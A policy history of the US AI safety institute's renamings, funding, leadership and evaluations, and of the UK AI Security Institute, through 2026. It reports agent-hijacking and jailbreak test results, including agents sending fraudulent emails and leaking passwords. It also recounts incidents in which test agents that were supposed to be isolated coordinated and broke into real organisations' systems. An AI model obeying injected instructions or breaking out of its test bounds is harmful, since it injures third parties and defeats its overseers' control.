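The cuts turned out much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that support the semiconductor industry and none of them technical staff, according to Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025). The people who tested models apparently kept their jobs. Axios noted that government scientists could easily find work in the private sector, so the threat alone may have led some of them to leave the institute.

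### Who defended it

The institute kept much of its support from 2024, but its supporters now talked more about China. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Meyer that cutting NIST would be "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy still stressed the dangers of AI, calling the institute the country's "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from the technology.

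In March eight organisations, including trade associations for software and internet companies, wrote to Lutnick to oppose cuts at NIST, according to FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball, tech groups warn*. By then, advocates of regulation were also defending the existence of a body they had thought too weak. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding rules for frontier models, signed despite the letter's praise for the Commerce Department's "light-touch, non-regulatory approach".

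The signatories reminded Lutnick that NIST's work on AI had begun in Trump's first term. They also suggested "a reshaped approach" that would tie NIST's expertise to security and economic needs, which is close to what Lutnick announced three months later. He may not have needed persuading, since at his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a light-touch model for AI, with American standards that the rest of the world would follow.

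Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and other Democrats in Congress also objected to the dismissals and asked Lutnick to explain them. Cybersecurity Dive described the dismissals as part of a plan to cut about 20% of the department's workforce. Because no statute established the institute, Lutnick did not need the members' consent to close it.

### New instructions to research partners

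While the institute waited for a decision about its future, NIST revised its cooperative research agreement, the contract that sets out what its scientists and the consortium's outside researchers will do together. The new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members, according to Smith (2025), *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, which relied on reporting by Wired. The earlier version had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' answers, while the new one asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

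The wording resembled Trump's January order, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the policy had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners. Companies were under similar pressure. In March the House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten others about their past efforts to reduce bias, according to The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*.

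Smith, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that research on fairness finds measurable faults in products. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. For varieties other than standard American and British English, its answers scored 9% worse for comprehension and 25% worse for demeaning content. Customers who speak these varieties would get worse service from a chatbot, regardless of anyone's views on diversity policy.

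It is also reasonable to measure political slant in a model, for example by asking the same question about politicians of both parties and comparing the answers. But the instructions, as Smith quoted them, did not define ideological bias. A researcher who found that a model understood African American English poorly could not easily tell whether reporting this would count as reducing bias or as promoting a social agenda. In Britain, Kyle had told his institute not to work on bias, while NIST still asked its partners to look for bias, but of a different kind.

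The consortium then went quiet. NIST renamed it in May 2026 and expected its activities to "resume in earnest" that August, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Even its group on chemical and biological security, a subject Lutnick had chosen to keep, had to restart. One of the six planned groups would work with a research agency that serves the intelligence services to study misinformation and other weaknesses of language models. As in Britain, a subject that had become politically awkward survived where officials could connect it with security.

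### Lutnick's six tasks

Lutnick announced the renaming in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center would stay inside NIST, and he gave it six tasks.

| Task in the statement of June 2025 | Compared with US AISI |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards | Kept, but limited to security |
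| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Kept |
| Work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on tests | Kept |
| Assess American and adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition | New |
| Look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems | New |
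| Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for US dominance of AI standards | New |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content; testing environments for outside researchers | Missing from the statement |

The 2024 tests had covered hacking, biology, software and safeguards, and the first two remained central to the new remit. A developer that had been working with US AISI could therefore carry on almost as before. The National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security were also existing partners, having helped to test o1.

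Lutnick used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. He told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and did not mention loss of control, bias or other social harms. The more natural reading is that a risk is demonstrable if a test can detect the ability behind it, because Lutnick listed chemical weapons as an example, and by June 2025 nobody had shown that an AI model had helped to make one. On this reading the center could also test whether a model can copy itself or deceive its operators, although Lutnick did not ask it to. If officials instead count a risk as demonstrable only after it has harmed somebody, they could badly weaken the center's readiness mandate, because it would have no reason to prepare for anything new.

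Lutnick presented the renaming as a release from control, claiming that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The renaming lifted no restriction, because US AISI's only guidance for developers was voluntary and still in draft. Carvão (2025) called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he also promised to keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

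### The same institute or a different one

MacKenzie reported that Carson saw the announcement as continuity and as a sign of support from both parties. Carson's group also noted that Trump's budget proposal would maintain funding for AI research. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, described Lutnick as keeping the concern with safety while putting more emphasis on innovation.

In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described the change as part of a deeper shift in policy, from reducing long-term risks and holding developers publicly accountable to putting speed and international competition first. A Tech Policy Press article listed the change among several gains for technology companies under Trump, along with his orders to speed up the use of AI and a Republican attempt to stop states from regulating it.

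Some of the evidence for the second reading is weaker than it looks. Lutnick's description of the center as "industry's primary point of contact" in government sounds like a concession to companies, but Biden had given the institute almost the same role in October 2024.

The tasks concerning other countries are better evidence. US AISI had worked with foreign institutes to make tests more alike, whereas CAISI was to protect American companies from foreign rules. A laboratory can measure models honestly while its government lobbies for the companies that make them. Doing both is harder for one small office, because a test that finds a serious fault in an American model gives foreign regulators an argument for regulating it. In his list, Lutnick did not say which task should come first in that case.

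The renaming thus preserved most of the institute's work but changed its purpose. Lutnick had set the tasks in a press statement, and a later secretary could replace them in the same way. On 10 June, NIST (2025) told its outside advisers about the change on a slide. Another slide listed new leaders at the agency, most of whom, including the acting director, had temporary appointments.

### What the AI Action Plan asked of the center

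The White House published America's AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January, on 23 July 2025. Its main themes were deregulation, faster building permits, government purchasing and export controls, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan gave the former safety institute more work than these themes would suggest.

America's AI Action Plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAISI was also to assess the use of adversaries' AI systems in the American economy, especially in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Both tasks were already on Lutnick's list. The plan also called for CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist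 Party's positions, and to publish the results where appropriate.

The center would also help write guidance so that other government agencies could evaluate AI systems themselves, and it would hold meetings at least twice a year where officials and researchers could compare methods. It would help industry prepare for AI incidents. If a hospital's AI system failed, for example, the people responsible would need to know how to investigate the failure and whom to tell.

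The plan also brought back a subject that Lutnick had left out, research on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was to run a programme on it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. UK AISI was also funding research on control. The American planners justified the programme mainly on practical grounds, since the military cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The work is much the same when the motive is fear of losing control of AI.

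NIST received the more political task of revising its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A year earlier, Senator Cruz had complained about similar content in NIST's guidance on generative AI.

On the day of the plan's release, Trump also signed an order barring agencies from buying AI chatbots that display partisan bias, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The government was using its purchasing to influence how companies trained their models. It could have strengthened CAISI the same way, by buying only from developers that let the center test their models before release, but neither the order nor the plan included such a condition.

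The plan gave the center no legal powers and, as a policy document, could not fund it. The center's tasks had grown much faster than its resources. But the plan made it harder for other officials to treat the center as a leftover from the Biden administration. NIST later described its changes to the consortium as "mandated by America's AI Action Plan".

### DeepSeek

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, under the title *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had surprised American investors that January with R1, a cheap open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. CAISI compared R1, its updated version R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, from OpenAI, and Opus 4, from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some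 public and others it had built with universities and other agencies.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking, where the gap was widest. CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, finding that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

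The security results were more striking. In an agent hijacking test, a model does an ordinary task, such as sorting a user's email, and one of the messages contains an attacker's hidden instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and handed over passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

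Hijacking is a concern for a company that builds an email assistant on an open-weight model, because its customers would be the victims. Resistance to jailbreaks makes a model safer to offer to the public through a website, but it does little to stop criminals who download the model, because they can train its refusals away. This applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss as well as to DeepSeek's models.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

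Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer who adapts open-weight models, replied that the report was a political attack presented as science. He said that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware, and that its warnings blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not.

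He was right that the published findings did not include a backdoor, although looking for backdoors was one of the six tasks Lutnick had set. The test of political narratives is also open to objection because it measured agreement with only the Chinese government's claims. CAISI had a reason to choose China, since Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold the state's "core socialist values" and no American law has a similar requirement. A fairer design would still have included false claims that favor the US government, if only to show that the American models did not repeat them.

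The choice of targets was political, as the administration had already told the center to study adversaries' systems. That does not make the measurements wrong, and because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, anyone can download them and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. The political choice had more effect on what the public learned about American models, which CAISI was also testing. That summer its staff found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, they could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day and described them publicly in September.

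Disclosing a flaw after its repair is sensible, because earlier publication would help attackers, but it gives readers an uneven picture. CAISI itself announced the weaknesses of Chinese models, with comparisons and percentages, while the public learned about a weakness in an American product after its maker had fixed it. The joint reports of 2024 compared American models with one another and drew no conclusions about countries.

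### Kimi

Late in 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released in November. It judged the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. The model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

Including the English result suggests that the staff had not simply looked for the worst thing to say, since a report meant only to alarm Americans could have given just the Chinese-language result. Most American users would encounter the English result. The comparison also helps other testers, because anyone who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

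Evaluations of Chinese models gave the center work that Republicans wanted to use, which US AISI had lacked. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited the DeepSeek findings in a letter that he copied to Lutnick and the director of the National Security Agency. Budd (2026) wrote that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI would "only become more critical".

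## 2026: The American center moves closer to the White House

In June 2026, the same month Senator Budd cited CAISI's findings on DeepSeek, White House officials told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. They had become more interested in testing since the spring because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Mythos could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Several officials now wanted a say in how the government tested such models. CAISI, which already tested them, was a small office in another department.

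### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration, and some officials thought this explained Burns's removal. The appointment also raised a legitimate concern, because Burns would have led tests of his former employer's models. Senator Cruz had warned in 2024 about people from large technology companies running the institute. But governments can handle such a conflict by keeping an official out of decisions about a former employer, and Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety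 in July. If a past job at one unpopular company disqualifies people, the center will find it harder to recruit, because many of the specialists it needs have worked for the leading developers.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that he was leaving after three months. It gave no reason, though one official indicated that Fall had always been an interim appointment. If so, his departure was less alarming than it looked, but it also meant that the department had put a temporary director in charge while the government was rewriting its policy on testing. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the center still had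 no permanent head in November.

Around April, Lutnick, the cabinet member responsible for the center, also invited two White House officials to manage it with him, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, which CNA published. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The change became public only in October.

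### A framework for testing before release

In May CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Google and xAI had not been part of the 2024 agreements, so the center now had arrangements with most of the leading American developers. White House officials then told it to take down the announcement while they finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. There is no public sign that any of the companies withdrew.

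Trump nearly signed the order in late May. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing ceremony but cancelled it after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China.

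He signed a revised version on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House also added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies had to consult.

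The process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is voluntary for developers and works as follows:

1. The lead agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model that it is still building meets the threshold.
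3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. This time limit is clearer than in the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, for which NIST had announced no minimum or maximum period. But no developer has to take part, and Trump ruled out requiring a licence or permission before release.

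The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order did not mention CAISI. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that a new group would duplicate the center's work, but the overlap was limited to hacking. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so the new process did not replace CAISI's tests in biology and chemistry.

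OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed the order, Geo News reported. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called it a step in the right direction. He added that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. The center kept testing models internally and working with other agencies. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. In response, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was cooperating closely.

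The reason given is partly plausible. If the National Security Agency is building a secret test of hacking ability, a civilian office might reveal the test's threshold by publishing hacking scores for the same models. But that doesn't explain why the center had to stop publishing work on other subjects, such as censorship in Chinese models.

The reason should also have stopped applying on 1 August, when the agencies' 60 days to build the benchmark and design the framework ended. Members of Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The center was still not publishing in November.

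Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing. OpenAI sided with the center. In early June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated tests. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, which could only advise it, whereas security officials might delay the release of a model they judged too risky.

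The new framework was secret too. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for information about it and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### A ban the center did not decide

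Also in June, the government blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, on national security grounds. Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later and said the company had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The Commerce Department had imposed the restrictions through export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad. The department's AI testing center has no legal powers of its own.

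Transformer reported that the center was only marginally involved. Its staff had apparently tested the model days before the ban, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic. But Politico named no one from the center among those in the first discussions, who included Cairncross, Lutnick, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several White House aides. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. The government also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, again with little involvement from the center.

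A readiness mandate is meant for situations much like this one. A new model alarmed the government, which had skilled testers and, unusually, a legal power to act, yet the people who used that power seem to have paid little attention to the tests. The center may have helped privately, by explaining to officials what the model could do or by telling Anthropic what to fix, but there is little public evidence of this. In the documents that accompanied GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the developers listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

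In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department was listed as a participant, but CAISI was not. The same month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. NDTV pointed out that developing standards and evaluating models were already among CAISI's main tasks.

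### The summer break-ins and the September accord

In July some agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. CAISI kept a low profile during these events.

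The incidents also involved a problem that a measurement agency is well placed to work on. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight, and they miss serious mistakes made along the way. Similarly, a test that checks only the final answer would give a perfect score to an agent that found the answer by breaking into somebody else's computer.

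Pressure for action came partly from inside the industry. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic then wrote an essay in favour of slower progress. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House, NDTV Profit reported. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

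The companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their systems can do. They were to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee would oversee the teams and judge whether the companies were keeping to the accord, and was to meet by 31 January 2027. iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, reported these deadlines in early December, after the companies met government officials to discuss next steps.

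Unlike the promises at Bletchley, the accord has deadlines, so it is easier to check. By February 2027, for example, anyone will be able to ask whether the committee has met. Townhall praised the accord as faster than years of rulemaking, and speed is an advantage when models change every few months. However, as the Associated Press noted, the companies can restrict outside evaluators' access or stop using them. The administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation that works on technology, asked what role was left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outsiders. The administration had not publicly answered that question by November.

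### "Super intelligence" and a third name

In September Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, websites and non-statutory documents. Agencies did not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general web page on AI "Super intelligence".

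Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but the new official term "super intelligence" also covers email spam filters. This is a problem for a body that tests for loss of control, because an official who wants to warn about systems beyond human ability no longer has a separate word for them. Trump later said he was banning the term "artificial intelligence" altogether, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), though most publications have kept using it.

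Under this policy CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The second renaming is less informative about the center than the first, because the September order applied to every agency, while in 2025 Lutnick had renamed one office and given it new tasks. The Pentagon's AI office was likewise renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and the department said that its existing programmes would continue. Still, the American body had now had three names in less than three years, and had not had long to build a reputation under any of them.

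On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its job is to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. In November the Justice Department set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton against fraud and foreign interference. Trump also asked his council of science and technology advisers to report on the risks of AI.

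Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that these appointments framed model safety as a matter of national security, requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A similar shift had taken place in Britain in 2025, when security became the accepted reason for testing AI and the institute's official remit dropped other harms.

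### Loss of independence, or more influence

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI. In November the Associated Press reported the informal arrangement under which the center's officials answer to a White House office. The accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that the three officials have moved.

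Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. For example, the center's staff might find, a week before an American model's planned release, that it readily helps people write malicious software. At NIST, a scientist's first duty would be to get the measurement right and report it. White House officials would also have to consider the company's objections, the race with China and the president's promise not to hold AI back. They might have good reasons to delay the finding, but outsiders would not know it existed. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

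Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. June's events support the argument about prominence. White House officials decided what happened to Mythos and Fable, and the center's staff would have had a better chance of influencing those officials from an office in the same building. The argument about money is weaker, because the center's regular funding comes from Congress.

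The two readings are compatible, since the center may well gain influence inside the government and lose its public voice. But NIST protected it less than critics of the move imply. White House officials removed a director in April and stopped the center's reports in June, while it was still firmly inside the agency. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, as Transformer notes, and the institute still publishes. Working closely with the head of government doesn't have to silence a scientific body, so the missing reports are a greater worry than the move towards the White House.

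### Work that continued

Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since its creation. That month NIST opened a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

The clearest example of continuity is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in the autumn by Scale AI, which builds data and tests for AI developers. The partnership behind it began in February 2025, when the center was still US AISI, and the project continued through both renamings. Government officials chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a synthesis that works equally well for a useful and a dangerous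 substance, whereas most earlier benchmarks asked openly harmful questions. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67%. The models often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve harmful ends. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

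A score of 67% does not mean that a novice could make a weapon, because someone who cannot tell which third of the answers are wrong may fail at the first bad step. The finding about refusals is more useful because it gives developers a specific problem to fix. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

Scale published these results while the center's own reports remained suspended, so a partner can keep some of the center's work public. But Scale sells testing services, and readers cannot see the questions, so they have to trust its account of them.

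### Ten million dollars and a bill

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for 2026, the same ceiling as in 2024. A $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over two years, brought its total for the year to about $15 million. The loan explains why Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American center's, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

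On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer's sources gave another reason, a House rule that stopped the committee from exceeding $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

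The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the center could then do much the same work as now, a little better. Testing would remain voluntary. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a more ambitious bill that would require frontier developers to hire an auditor licensed through a program run by the center. Most Democrats would not accept that bill's limits on state AI laws, and it had little chance of passing in that Congress.

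A law like the June bill would probably have prevented the second renaming, since the September order did not cover statutory documents. But the White House could still have pushed out Burns, and the center would have kept publishing reports only if the law had explicitly required it to.

The bill had apparently gone no further by early December. In November the Democrats won majorities in the midterm elections, and Engadget expected them to investigate technology companies' dealings with the government. The new majorities will not necessarily hurt the bill, because the committee's Democrats also voted for it. But if it does not pass both chambers before the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, as the 2024 bills did, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump would still have to sign a new version, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

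## 2026: Britain's institute grows while Parliament debates powers over developers

In October 2026, while the American center's reports were still suspended, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech in London about factory inspectors. Narayan (2026) explained in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. So in 1833 the government created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has more than a hundred technical experts by Narayan's count, but no law to enforce.

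### Staff, money and tests

The science department, which founded the institute, no longer exists, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over its cybersecurity bill, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Narayan, who now attends cabinet, is a minister in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The select committee that scrutinises his department reported on the institute in November, so the institute, which has kept its name, has probably moved there too. The cybersecurity bill became the main vehicle for new powers over AI, but the ministers who manage it now work in a different department from the minister who speaks for the institute.

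The Budget of 28 October added £120 million to the £240 million the institute had received in the 2025 Spending Review. If the government spends the new money over the same three or four years, the institute will have between £90 million and £120 million a year, about twice what it had at the start. Ministers also promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers justified the spending on economic grounds, arguing that Britain would benefit from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand cyberattacks and biological threats.

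One of the institute's main findings was that AI models could complete increasingly long hacking tasks without human help. Its staff measure a task's length by roughly how long a skilled person would need to do it. In December 2025 they estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

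If models can do one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every eight months, they will manage eight-hour tasks in two years, or tasks of about 28 hours if it doubles every five months. Neither rate is a safe forecast, because one strong new model can greatly change an estimate based on a small number of models. But the December estimate was out of date within about two months, and an office that tested models only occasionally would have missed the change.

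### The interruption of access

For part of 2026 the institute could not test some of the most advanced American models because the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The only affected model he named was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model.

On 12 October Narayan announced that testing had resumed. The institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It could again test major American models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. The interruption probably lasted a few months at most, since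 the developers of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 had credited the institute with finding weaknesses in those models earlier in the year.

Until then, worries about the institute's access had mostly been about companies. In 2024 MPs had asked ministers to name any developer that refused to hand over a model. There is no sign that a developer refused in this case. Muncaster did not describe the legal basis of the restriction, but the US government had used export controls in June to block Anthropic's two most advanced models. Such controls bind a company regardless of what it has promised Britain.

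It also limits what a British law could achieve. Suppose Parliament had given the institute a right to test any model before its sale in Britain, and the US government had then forbidden Google to share Gemini 4 Argon with foreign testers. Google would have had to disobey one government or keep the model out of Britain. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, and Britain would have lost both the test and the product. A legal right of access would help if a company were reluctant, but not much if the company's own government forbade the test. Britain would then have to rely on diplomacy and on American developers finding the institute's tests useful.

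Narayan partly acknowledged this in his October speech. He said other countries were developing much of the technology Britain would depend on. He called this a question of "democratic power" as well as national security, because if the British state could not control the technology, neither could the people it represented.

### A promise to legislate

Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as a LabourList contributor recalled in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). After the election, the new government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

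By December 2025 ministers had not introduced a bill to do either. The LabourList contributor blamed "competing priorities" and wanted a bill to ban the development of AI beyond human ability and make the institute the regulator enforcing the ban.

The promise to put the institute on a statutory footing was easier to keep than the promise of binding regulation. Binding regulation would impose costs on American companies at a time when the US government was complaining about foreign rules, and would require ministers to decide how much risk was too much. A statutory footing would have needed only a few clauses to establish the institute and its duties, and would have cost developers nothing. Ministers probably delayed it because they had tied it to regulation.

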